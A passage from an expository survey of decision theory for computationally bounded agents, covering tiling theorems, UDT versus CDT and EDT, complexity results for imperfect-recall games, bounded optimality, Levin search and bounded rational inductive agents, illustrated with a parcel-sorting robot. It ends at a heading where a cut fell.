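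### Letting the agent learn what its later choices are worth

The 2026 working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces perfect faith with estimates that improve over time. The note is unsigned and shows no sign of peer review. Eduard Kapelko probably wrote it, because it appears on the website of a doctoral student in mathematics who signs as "Ed" and lists a "cyclic ablation paper" among his projects, and Kapelko wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

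The note first allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε. A rewrite can then look at most ε better than leaving the program alone. In the belt example, the sorter expected 8.4 instead of 9, so ε was 0.6, which is also how much better the rewrite looked. The error enters at one step of Demski's proof and the other steps carry it through unchanged, so it does not grow.

An agent with limited computation may also misjudge which later response is best, or be unsure that it will follow its own rule. It may give different estimates to a rewrite and its look-alike with the same forced response, although their true values are equal. These errors add to the bound. If the four errors are at most 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, a rewrite can look better by at most 0.55.

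The agent then faces the same decisions round after round, as a BRIA, which tests rival decision rules by the rewards they promise and deliver. If εₜ is the total error in round t, the note's main theorems state that, under certain conditions,

(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) / T → 0 as T grows.

The average error can approach zero while large errors keep occurring. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero in all others. The average is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million, but by then there have been 1,000 rounds in which a rewrite may have looked better than it was. In any one of them, the agent could permanently replace its decision rule, and the theorem would then no longer apply to it. The theorems also give no limit on how many rounds the agent needs before the average becomes small.

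The note keeps Demski's restriction on rewrites and fine-grained fairness, and also requires conditions on how the agent's decisions relate to each other. One version assumes *branch independence*, meaning that the agent's response to one observation is no evidence about its response to another. It also assumes that one response is best however the agent responds to the other observation.

An example from the note, adapted to the sorter, shows why branch independence matters. Suppose a slow belt is worth 0.9 with a firm grip and 0.2 with a light one, while a fast belt is worth 0.8 and 0.1. The slow belt is better with either grip. But if choosing the slow belt were a sure sign of a light grip later, and choosing the fast belt a sure sign of a firm one, the slow belt would be worth 0.2 and the fast belt 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, and branch independence rules out this kind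 of correlation between the agent's own decisions.

A weaker condition, *realised domination*, can replace branch independence. It requires only that the response the agent settles on is best whatever happens at the other observation. The agent can check this from its own estimates, but it may settle on a policy that is not the best one available. Both versions of the theorem also assume that the truly best response at the first observation is not a self-modification, which comes close to assuming what the theorem is supposed to prove.

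The remaining version avoids these conditions if the agent commits to exploring. The agent must try every combination of responses infinitely often, but in an ever smaller fraction of rounds. It need not carry out an irreversible rewrite, because it can try the look-alike together with the response that the rewrite would have forced. However, each combination must keep the same average reward over time, and the agent must survive the experiments. An agent that makes a decision only once cannot use this method.

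All three versions assume that the agent and its successor share a logical inductor. The note does not cover what happens if the sorter replaces the program that forms its estimates, which would create two sets of prices. It therefore leaves out a successor that reasons better than its predecessor, the case Vingean reflection was meant to address.

### Bad rules that approve of themselves

Even a complete tiling theorem would not show that a decision theory is right. A sorter that always chooses the north belt and ranks every rewrite last is stable, but it sorts badly. Demski's first theorem likewise holds for any utility function and any prior, even if the prior is wrong. If a UDT agent starts out certain that Omega's coin lands heads 95% of the time, paying appears to be worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses. If the coin is in fact fair, the agent gives up $45 a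 game on average, and it will keep refusing however many tails it sees.

Demski presents tiling as a condition that a rational agent should meet, without claiming that every agent that meets it is rational. A theory that recommends its own replacement, as CDT does, is in some sense inconsistent. Designers could also use a tiling theorem to work out when an agent will keep a safety property that they have other grounds for giving it. To decide which properties are worth keeping, Demski suggests asking when people would have cause to wish that they had built the agent differently. In *Abram Demski*, a page about his work for the research mentoring programme MATS, he accepts that fundamental unknowns remain about how one agent can trust another.

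The coin example depends on a prior that no evidence can correct. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI systems are unlikely to get stuck with such priors, but other researchers on updatelessness disagree. A tiling theorem cannot resolve this disagreement, because it evaluates the agent's decisions using the prior in question.

Defenders of CDT can also deny that giving an agent reason to rewrite itself is a fault in the theory. They may hold that CDT correctly identifies the rational act in each situation, and that this act is sometimes to install a different decision procedure. On this view, the predictor rewards agents for being disposed to act irrationally, and it makes sense to acquire that disposition if the reward is large enough. They can therefore agree with supporters of UDT that nobody should build an agent that applies CDT afresh to every choice. But the two sides would still build different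 agents if the predictor had filled the box before the designer started work, because a designer who follows CDT would then have no reason to make the agent give up the $1,000.

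## Comparing decision theories by the computation they require

Designers who follow different decision theories may build programs that need very different amounts of computation. Suppose an agent may receive any of 20 observations and can respond to each with one of three acts. UDT 1.0 picks one act at a time, so it evaluates three acts when an observation arrives, and 60 if it eventually receives all 20. CDT and EDT agents also evaluate three acts per observation. UDT 1.1 evaluates whole policies, and there are 3²⁰ of them, or about 3.5 billion.

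Each additional observation adds three evaluations to the first total and triples the second. At a billion evaluations a second, UDT 1.1 needs 3.5 seconds for 20 observations and about 385 years for 40. As McAllister points out, it does all this work before it receives any input, and if it remembers the best policy, it never has to calculate another expected utility. This suits an agent that has more time to compute before it receives observations than after, but the agent has to plan for every possible observation, including those it never receives.

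### When a policy splits into parts

UDT 1.1 needs 3.5 billion evaluations only if it searches through every policy. If the expected utility is a sum of 20 terms that each depend on a single response, the agent can choose each response separately, with 60 evaluations. If the responses fall into five groups of four and affect each other only within a group, the agent needs 5 × 3⁴ = 405 evaluations. If they form a row in which each response affects only its neighbours, the agent can work along the row and evaluate 19 × 9 = 171 pairs.

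Working along the row is an example of *dynamic programming*, which solves each small part once and reuses the result. It works only if a better plan for one part always improves the whole plan, a property called monotonicity. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) compares criteria for making a series of choices. Dynamic programming finds the best strategy in polynomial time for the monotonic criteria. The problem is NP-hard for some other criteria, such as the Choquet integral, which weights outcomes by numbers that need not add up as probabilities do. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving one.

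An expected utility maximizer can plan each branch of an ordinary decision tree separately, but a predictor can link the branches. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent can't plan its response to heads separately, because that response also determines what it gets on tails. A predictor that looks at one response adds little computation, but one that pays according to a pattern across all 20 responses may force the agent to compare every combination of them.

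A single evaluation can also take a long time, because the "mathematical intuition" that supplies UDT's probabilities has no stated running time. McAllister notes that Dai leaves open how far it can read the source code of the programs that make up the world. If it has to reproduce a predictor's one-second simulation for each evaluation, 60 evaluations take a minute and 3.5 billion take 110 years.

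The smaller count for UDT 1.0 also leaves out the work of estimating what the agent would do after the other 19 observations, an estimate it needs to evaluate each response. If the agent runs its own program to find out, it starts the regress of an agent simulating itself. If it guesses, it may settle for the $10 in the coin example.

### The best plan for an agent that forgets

Complexity theory allows a more careful comparison. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that forgets things it once knew. This can describe an agent designed to forget for privacy, copies of one program that cannot share what they see, or an agent that doesn't know later what it did in a simulated test.

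The game is a tree. At each branching point, either the agent or chance picks a branch, and each path ends in a payoff. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. A strategy assigns a probability to each act available at each information set. If a path passes through the same information set more than once, the agent is *absentminded*.

For example, suppose the sorter's arm controller restarts after every movement and forgets what it did. When the controller receives the prompt "arm", it can turn the arm left, turn it right or stop. After a right turn it receives the prompt "grip" and can grip firmly or lightly. Turning left, then right, then gripping firmly earns 5. Turning right at once and gripping lightly earns 1, and everything else earns nothing. Let l and r be the probabilities of turning left and right, and f the probability of a firm grip.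 In this version of an example by Tewolde and colleagues, the expected utility is

U = 5lrf + r(1 − f).

The strategy that is *best in advance* has the highest U before the game starts. Here the controller should turn left or right with equal probability and always grip firmly, which earns 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25 on average. It has to randomise because any fixed response to "arm" would be the same both times. UDT 1.1 would also choose this strategy if its policies could include probabilities.

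In an *EDT equilibrium*, the agent cannot gain by changing its response to one prompt, if it assumes it makes the same change every time it receives that prompt. "Turn right and grip lightly" is an EDT equilibrium that earns only 1. Turning right is best with a light grip, and a light grip is best if the arm always turns right at once. The controller would have to change both responses to reach 1.25.

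A strategy is a *CDT equilibrium* if the agent cannot gain by departing from it once, assuming that it otherwise keeps to the strategy, even when it receives the same prompt again. "Stop and grip firmly" is a CDT equilibrium that earns nothing. A single left turn earns nothing because the controller will stop at the next prompt, and a single right turn earns nothing with a firm grip. The strategy is not an EDT equilibrium, because changing both arm movements to an even chance of left and right would earn 1.25.

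Tewolde and colleagues pair each theory with a rule for estimating where the agent is in the game. Suppose the controller turns left or right with equal probability, so that half of all runs have one "arm" prompt and half have two. When the prompt appears, the rule for CDT (generalised thirding) counts prompts and assigns probability 1/3 to being in a run with only one prompt. The rule for EDT (generalised double halving) counts runs and assigns 1/2.

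### How hard each solution is to find

An exact solution may require irrational probabilities, which no program can print in full. Complexity theorists studying exact solutions have therefore asked whether some strategy reaches a given expected utility. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger.

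The following classes apply if a small error is acceptable. "High accuracy" means that the running time may grow only as a power of the number of digits of accuracy. "Low accuracy" means that each additional digit may multiply the running time by a fixed factor. The EDT results assume a fixed limit on the number of acts per prompt.

| Solution | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best in advance (can a strategy reach a given value?) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
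| EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PLS contains problems that a program can solve by making improvements until none is left, although this may take exponentially many steps. CLS is a smaller class for searches that move smoothly, as gradient descent does. Most researchers believe CLS problems are easier in general than the hardest PLS problems, and that neither class contains an NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this.

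The 2023 paper left the complexity class of the EDT problem open. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) settled it for a limited number of acts. Without that limit, no polynomial-time method exists, even for low accuracy, unless NP = ZPP, meaning that randomised programs could solve every NP problem exactly in polynomial time on average. The 2024 paper also measures gains from before the game starts, which removes a technical condition that the earlier CDT result needed because of prompts the agent almost never receives.

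CDT equilibria are easier to find because they only require that no tiny change in the probabilities raises U in proportion to the size of the change. If the controller takes a probability of 0.1 from "stop" and splits it equally between "left" and "right", U rises to 5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125. A change ten times smaller raises U by a hundred times less, so this gain does not violate the CDT condition. To check a CDT equilibrium, the agent only has to compare one act at a time, whereas checking an EDT equilibrium can require maximising a complicated polynomial.

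Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computation. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because CDT equilibrium is also a weaker requirement. Every strategy that is best in advance is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Finding a CDT equilibrium therefore cannot be harder than finding an EDT equilibrium, but the one the agent finds may be worse. In another of their examples, an agent answers two different prompts and earns 2 for answering "right" both times, 1 for answering "left" both times and nothing for mixed answers. "Always left" is an equilibrium under both theories, and it remains one even if the payoff for "always right" rises to a million.

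The gap between CDT and EDT also depends on absentmindedness, which means receiving the same prompt more than once on one path. If the agent is never absentminded, the two kinds of equilibrium are identical. If it forgets nothing at all, it can find the best strategy in polynomial time. The complexity classes describe how worst-case difficulty grows as games get larger, so they cannot be used to predict how long any theory needs for a particular game with 20 observations.

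The comparison also doesn't carry over directly to the usual CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs the agent's program and the agent cannot tell whether it is in the simulation, the problem becomes a game with absentmindedness. The CDT equilibrium is then to take one box, since the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulated copy, whose choice determines whether the box is filled. The usual CDT agent, which takes both boxes, is sure that it is not in the simulation.

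The gap widens with several players. A CDT equilibrium always exists, and finding one is in the class PPAD, as is finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games. An EDT equilibrium may not exist, and deciding approximately whether one does is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

### Utility functions that keep choices separate

All these theories maximise expected utility, which can be too hard to compute even when the problem involves no predictors or forgetting. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara considers a shopper who faces hundreds of products, or an investor who can buy shares in thousands of firms. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of products or firms, but the shopper has limited time to choose.

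Camara calls choices *rational* if they maximise the expected value of some utility function. They are *tractable* if a program could make them in polynomial time, measured against the length of the menu's description. In the simplest case the choices are also *symmetric*, so a dollar from one firm is worth the same as a dollar from another. Camara proves that if P ≠ NP, choices with all three properties must come from a utility function of the form

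u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

The assumption P ≠ NP means that some NP problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe it, though nobody has proved it. Someone with a utility function of this form can make each choice without considering the others, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* reaches the same conclusion for choices based on the agent's own probabilities, but also requires monotonicity.

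To see why linked choices are hard, suppose an investor can buy one of two shares in each of five firms. One share pays only if the summer is wet and the other only if it is dry, and both are equally likely. The firms pay 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. If the investor's utility is the total income, either share in a firm is as good as the other. If utility is the square root of the total, the best plan splits the income evenly, with 8 + 7 from one kind of weather and 6 + 5 + 4 from the other. The expected utility is then √15, or about 3.9, compared with about 2.7 if every share pays in the same weather. An even split is easy to find for five firms, but the general problem is NP-complete, and 40 firms have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

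The sorter gets a utility of 1 for each parcel on the right belt, so it can treat parcels separately if no placement affects another. If a belt jams when it gets too many parcels, the choices become linked, though some links are still manageable. Camara's more general result drops symmetry but needs a stronger assumption, roughly that certain NP problems take exponential time even for programs with some extra help. Under that assumption, an agent can maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if the links between its choices are sparse enough. They are sparse enough when the choices form a row and each affects the next, but not when utility depends on the square root of a grand total.

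A worst-case limit can seem too strict, because a program may solve 99% of problems in a minute and need a year for the rest. Camara replies that the agent could stop after a minute and pick something reasonable. Its choices would then be tractable but would no longer maximise expected utility in every case. Camara therefore sees the objection as a reason to relax the definition of rationality, not that of tractability.

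Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, shows that for many objectives with dense links, a tractable agent cannot both guarantee itself some fixed share of the best possible payoff and choose as if it were maximising a utility function. This result needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. If the agent gives up choosing as if it were maximising a utility function, polynomial-time methods can guarantee at least half of the best payoff. Camara concludes that such an agent can be objectively better off with rules of thumb that look irrational to an observer.

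These theorems compare utility functions. They give no reason to prefer CDT, EDT or UDT, since all three maximise expected utility. An agent whose utility function has dense links has to accept approximate choices under any of the three.

### Fixing the amount of thought in advance

UDT has a further difficulty, because an agent also learns by computing. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for the $10 if the digit is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit values a policy of paying at $45, as before. If it first calculates that the digit is odd, it values the same policy at −$10.

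The answer therefore depends on how long the mathematical intuition runs before the agent compares policies. The agent pays if the time limit is short and refuses if it is long. It has to set the limit before it decides, but any calculation that helps it choose a good limit may also reveal something about the digit. Stopping early is also a problem if the agent might need the digit for another task. It could decide in advance where to use the digit if it could list every situation in which the digit would matter, but making such a list is the kind of global planning that makes UDT 1.1 so slow.

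Critics of updatelessness argue that for this reason it won't solve most problems between agents that predict each other. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. A driver who finds out what the other will do and then responds is easy to exploit, because an opponent who knows this will go straight. So a driver may prefer to commit to going straight before thinking about the opponent. If she thinks there is a 95% chance that the opponent will notice and swerve, the expected payoff of committing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. An opponent who reasons the same way makes the same commitment, and they crash.

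As defenders point out, an updateless agent can still learn what its opponent will do and then take the action that is best according to its prior. This protects the agent from exploitation, but the action may still be a bad one. The prior determines which discoveries can change the agent's action, and two agents with different priors may respond to discoveries in ways that clash. Letting the agent learn first and then choose which facts to use doesn't avoid the problem. If that choice depends on what the agent has learned, an opponent can exploit the dependence. Otherwise, the agent is relying on its prior again.

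Another proposal is for the agent to accept the results of all its calculations but judge its responses to observations by its prior. It would never have a reason to stop thinking, and it would still pay when Omega tosses an ordinary coin. It would refuse to pay in the case of π, but supporters of the proposal consider this loss tolerable because such cases are probably rare. Critics answer that bargaining between agents that model each other can have the same structure, and that other agents might not follow the rule.

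A driver could also discourage early commitments by sometimes going straight against an opponent who has made one. If she does so with probability q, the opponent's expected payoff is (1 − q) × 1 − q × 10 = 1 − 11q. If q is above 1/11, or about 9%, this is less than the 0 that each driver gets when both swerve. The threat works if the opponent foresees it and both agree on which outcomes are fair. An opponent with a different idea of fairness might punish her in return.

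These problems arise only if someone can predict the agent better than chance, and an agent can make such predictions require a lot of computation. It could base its choice on a long calculation that picks one of many branches at random, so the predictor would have to examine many branches while the agent follows only one. But an agent that nobody can predict also loses the million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

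### Rational or computable, but not both

According to a broader argument, no program can follow any decision theory perfectly. An agent could be asked whether a given program halts and paid for correctly answering "yes" or "no". A rational agent always takes the option that pays more, so it would answer correctly for every program. No program can do that, so no program is perfectly rational.

The argument is valid if being rational means always choosing the option that is actually best. By that standard, a person who takes a bet at good odds and loses has been irrational. Decision theories usually require only the best choice given the agent's beliefs, and an agent that gives "halts" a probability of 70% can reasonably answer "yes". The argument applies again if those beliefs must obey ordinary probability theory, which requires logical omniscience. It is therefore an objection to theories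 that assume such beliefs, and a much weaker one to a theory that starts from the prices of a logical inductor.

In his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, Jan Leike suggests the weaker requirement that an ideal agent be *limit computable*, meaning that some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. The halting question meets this standard, because a program can answer "no" while it runs the other program and change to "yes" if that program stops. But an observer cannot be sure that a "no" is final, and a sorter with ten seconds per parcel cannot wait indefinitely for a correction.

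### Whether cost counts against a theory

Some people conclude that a decision theory is worse if it takes more computation to follow. Others reply that a theory only states which option is best, and that the amount of computation is a feature of the procedure an agent uses to find that option. A sum has a right answer even if nobody has time to add it up. Calling the one-minute program in Camara's example suboptimal 1% of the time already relies on a standard that ignores the time limit. A commenter on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* similarly defends updateless theories as ideals for limited agents to approximate.

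The weak point of this defence is the word "approximate". The post's main critic worries that an agent might do badly by imitating an ideal whose central features it can never have. Camara's result on approximate choices supports the general worry, because an agent that insists on behaving like a maximiser may be unable to guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff. This is a reason not to copy the ideal agent's behaviour, but Camara still judges the outcome by the ideal's standard, the expected value of the agent's original objective.

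Others argue that a standard no agent can meet is useless. Telling the sorter to find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies within ten seconds gives it no instruction it can carry out. A pass-or-fail standard also doesn't distinguish a good sorter from a bad one, since both fail. The computation a theory requires can also affect how an agent fares with others. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* raises the possibility that some agents will want to eliminate those they can't predict, in which case a theory that is hard to simulate could be dangerous to follow.

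Defenders of the ideal can answer that agents fail by different amounts. Even if nobody ever finds the best policy, a designer can rank two sorters by the utility they earn, including what they lose by taking time. This ranking still requires a decision theory, because designers who follow CDT and UDT disagree about which program is better when the predictor has already filled the boxes. Measuring running times would not settle that disagreement, because a theory that always chooses the north belt would require the least computation without being the best.

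The amount of computation a theory requires is therefore a strong objection to having an agent carry out the theory's calculation at every decision, but a weak objection to how the theory ranks options. These two issues are harder to separate for UDT. In the case of π, the agent's time limit determines which option UDT ranks first, so we cannot say what UDT recommends without specifying that limit.

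## Choosing a decision procedure when choosing also costs computation

UDT leaves open how long an agent should think. A designer can avoid that question by fixing the machine and asking which program would do best on it, counting whatever the program loses by being slow. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call such a program *bounded optimal*. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E. The bounded optimal program is

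l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

which means the l with the highest value among all the programs that M can run.

At least one program can always meet this standard, because the maximum is over programs rather than acts. A program that worked out the perfect chess move every time might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time and have a low V. The number of programs that fit in 8 megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one of them must have the highest expected score.

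Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose our parcel sorter has a quick label reader that takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time. The best program depends on how the environment treats delay:

- If the next parcel always comes after exactly ten seconds, the sorter should run only the slow reader, which scores 0.9.
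- If there is no deadline but each second costs 0.1, it should run only the quick reader. That earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the slow one.
- If the next parcel is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, it should run the quick reader and then the slow one, and use the best answer it has when the parcel comes. This earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The quick reader alone would earn 0.54 and the slow one 0.45.

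In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived about six times a minute. The sequence needed no extra hardware.

The definition does not say how to find the best program. In the mail example, the designers find it before the machine starts work, using dynamic programming. This takes time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of networks that can read the mail and L is their total running time. For 40 networks that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 units of time, n²L is about 1.3 million, so the search is easy. But the designers already have the networks and know how fast and how accurate each one is. A designer who also has to build the networks faces a much larger search.

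Russell and Subramanian also consider learning the readers from examples. With high probability, the resulting program is at most slightly worse than the best one, and the size of the gap depends on the errors in the readers and in the estimates of their quality. But the learning algorithm runs outside the agent, so its computation does not count against the agent's score. If the agent contains its own learner and has too little memory, there may be no stable best program, and the agent would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became outdated.

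A designer who doesn't know the deadlines can write a program that runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best method for two seconds, then for four, and so on, so the agent never has to decide how long to think. On a machine four times as fast, this program always has an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadlines.

### Charging an agent for the program it chooses

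In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) model an agent that chooses a program and whose utility depends on both the program's output and its *complexity*. Complexity can be the program's running time, memory use, size, or how hard it is to think of.

In one example, the agent must say whether a number of up to 40 binary digits is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and "pass" is worth 1. The agent loses 10 if its program runs for more than 2²⁰ (about a million) steps. Suppose the agent is sure a program gives correct answers but thinks the program will finish in time with probability p. A late correct answer is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the program's expected utility is 10p. The agent should use the program if p is above 10% and pass otherwise.

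If the agent in this example can choose its program after seeing the number, the best program does no arithmetic and just prints the correct answer, "prime" or "not prime". The agent cannot pick this program on purpose, because it doesn't know which answer is correct. Halpern and colleagues represent this ignorance with "impossible" states, in which a prime number counts as composite or a program stops sooner than it really would. The agent assigns probabilities to these states as it would to uncertain events such as the weather.

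*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects to this use of probability. Making estimates obey the laws of probability takes computation, so we can't expect estimates made in limited time to obey them. The model also doesn't count the computation the agent uses to calculate every program's expected utility and pick the highest, even if a designer adds a penalty for programs that are hard to find. The framework therefore describes well which program an agent would want, but it doesn't explain how a real agent could choose that program with limited computation.

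### Searching through all programs

The most direct way to find a program that solves a problem is to try them all. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method of doing this for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. The method gives shorter programs more time, as the Gödel machine's proof searcher does, and checks their outputs. If an l-bit program can produce and check a solution in time t, the search takes about 2ˡ × t. Chedid (2017) restates this bound in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*.

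For a program that runs for a millisecond, this comes to 2³⁰ milliseconds, or about 12 days, if the program is 30 bits long, and about 35 years if it is 40 bits long. A decision procedure takes much longer to check than a factor. If the sorter tests each candidate on 100 labels at two seconds each, t is 200 seconds, and finding a 30-bit label reader takes about 6,800 years.

Hutter's AIXItl applies the same brute force to whole agents. It considers every program of up to l bits that takes up to t steps per decision. Each program outputs an act and an estimate of the utility it will earn. Before its first decision, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate. At each decision, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the act with the highest estimate. A decision may therefore take about 2ˡ × t steps. If l is 30 and t steps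 take a millisecond, the sorter would need 12 days per parcel. AIXItl may also pass over an excellent program that underestimates its utility.

For a single well-defined problem, Hutter found a way to reduce the multiplying factor from 2ˡ to 5. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002), the designer supplies a program that gives correct answers, however slowly. The algorithm looks for proofs that some other program p always gives the same answers within a time limit tₚ(x), where x is the input. Meanwhile, it calculates the limits for the programs it has found so far and runs the one with the lowest. Its total running time is at most

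5 × tₚ(x) + d × (time needed to calculate tₚ(x)) + c.

The drawback is the size of d and c, which Chedid writes out. The constant d is 40 × 2ᵐ, where m is the combined length in bits of p and the formula for its time limit. The constant c grows at least as fast as 40 × 2ᶠ⁺¹, where f is the length of the proof. A 1,000-bit proof, about as long as a line of text, makes c larger than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Neither constant depends on the input, so the factor of 5 matters most for large enough inputs, but no real computer would ever receive inputs that large.

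Some problems have no fastest program. Hutter cites a theorem by Manuel Blum showing that certain problems have an endless series of programs, each faster than the one before. For example, program k might take 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps on any input of length n, once n is large enough. Whichever program the agent installs, the next one takes half the time on all but the shorter inputs, so an agent that had to find the fastest program before starting work would search forever.

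Blum's theorem is compatible with Hutter's algorithm, which is compared only with programs whose correctness and speed can be proved. No program can generate the whole of Blum's series. Because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, it also matters little to a sorter whose labels have at most 100 characters. The programs in the series keep getting longer, so only some of them fit in any given memory, and a bounded optimal program therefore exists even for a problem that has no fastest program.

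### What rewriting cannot add

Searching for a better program may change how quickly an agent answers, but it cannot make every question answerable. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) considers an agent with a fixed set of resources, meaning sources of answers such as databases, not time or memory. If a program with access to these resources can carry out all the agent's rewrites, then rewriting never lets the agent answer a type of yes-or-no question that no such program could answer at the start.

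One program can simulate the entire agent, including the part that proposes rewrites, the part that judges them, and any later versions of both. This program can decide anything the agent eventually decides. So an agent that can't solve the halting problem today cannot rewrite itself into one that can, however many levels of self-improvement it has.

This does not limit practical progress. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a table. The number of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, even though a slow program could have answered all of them from the beginning.

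An agent also cannot reduce the information it needs by rewriting itself. Suppose each parcel's label has three possible marks, each either present or absent. The correct rule sends a parcel south if an odd number of the marks in a certain subset are present. There are eight possible subsets, and each report from the scanner rules out at most half of those that remain, so the sorter may need three reports to find the rule, however it rewrites its learning method.

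However, it can waste reports. If it tries labels with marks 1 and 2, marks 1 and 3, and marks 2 and 3, the third report follows from the first two, and two candidate rules remain. A label with only mark 1 would have told them apart. Lu proves that a self-rewriting learner can always finish with the minimum number of questions if a fixed part of its program blocks redundant ones. The designer must also guarantee in advance that the correct rule is of the expected kind. No general program can establish this from the code for the possible rules.

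Lu also tested whether a learner benefits from rewriting its method for choosing questions. In a task with 12 marks, the kinds of input the learner usually met changed halfway through. The learner was scored on the share of inputs whose answers it could already be certain of, averaged over the time it spent asking questions. Self-revision helped it recover from the change, with a score of 50% afterwards, compared with 9% for a fixed set of questions. But a simple fixed rule that always picked the most useful next question scored 53% and needed only about one thirteenth as many of the main calculations as self-revision. The experiment covers one artificial family of tasks, so revision might do better where nobody knows a good fixed rule.

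### Letting rules compete for control

An agent can also compare decision rules while it works, by following them and recording the reward each one brings. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer define a *bounded rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, which makes a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. In each round, every rule on the agent's list recommends an option and promises a reward.

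Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round:

1. Each rule bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the rule with the highest bid, and takes that bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winning rule pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every rule on the active list gets a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each rule's allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time.

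Suppose rule A promises 0.6 and always delivers it, while rule B promises 0.9 but delivers only 0.3. Each rule starts with 1 unit of money, and the allowance in round n is 0.1/n.

| Round | A's money | B's money | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | B | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A | 0.60 |
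| 4 | 1.18 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | A | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | B | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.32 | A | 0.60 |

B loses most of its money in round 1 because it pays 0.9 and gets back 0.3. It then has to save its allowances until it can outbid A again, which happens in rounds 5 and 92 and around round 1,840. The agent never stops testing B, but the tests become so rare that they hardly affect its average reward. The four tests in 1,840 rounds reduce its total reward by 1.2 units, or less than 0.001 per round. If B's promise had been true, B would have got its money back each time and kept control.

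The formal definition has two requirements. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a rule keeps promising more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing the rule, and the total amount by which rewards fall short of the rule's promises in those tests must grow without limit. The agent may therefore ignore a rule's high promises only if it has good evidence that the rule promises too much.

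These requirements guarantee that the agent's average reward eventually reaches L if, in every round, a quick calculation can identify an option that pays at least L. One of the rules on the list recommends that option and promises exactly L. Since the option always pays at least that much, the agent can estimate less than L in only finitely many rounds. It also can't keep overestimating, so its average reward must eventually reach L. For similar reasons, an agent that bets on distant binary digits of π learns to value a digit at ½, provided no calculation it can run predicts the digits better than chance.

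A BRIA can also handle offers that depend on its own choice. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it would take and would then prefer the other one, which is a contradiction. A BRIA considers only the rewards it actually receives. It gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first almost every time. Similarly, it learns to take one box if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly.

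Many learning algorithms evaluate their choices by *regret* instead, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned with another option. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because of a version of Newcomb's problem. In it, an agent that always picks the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have paid 1. An agent that always picks the second option has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret leads to the lower reward.

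### What the competition costs and leaves out

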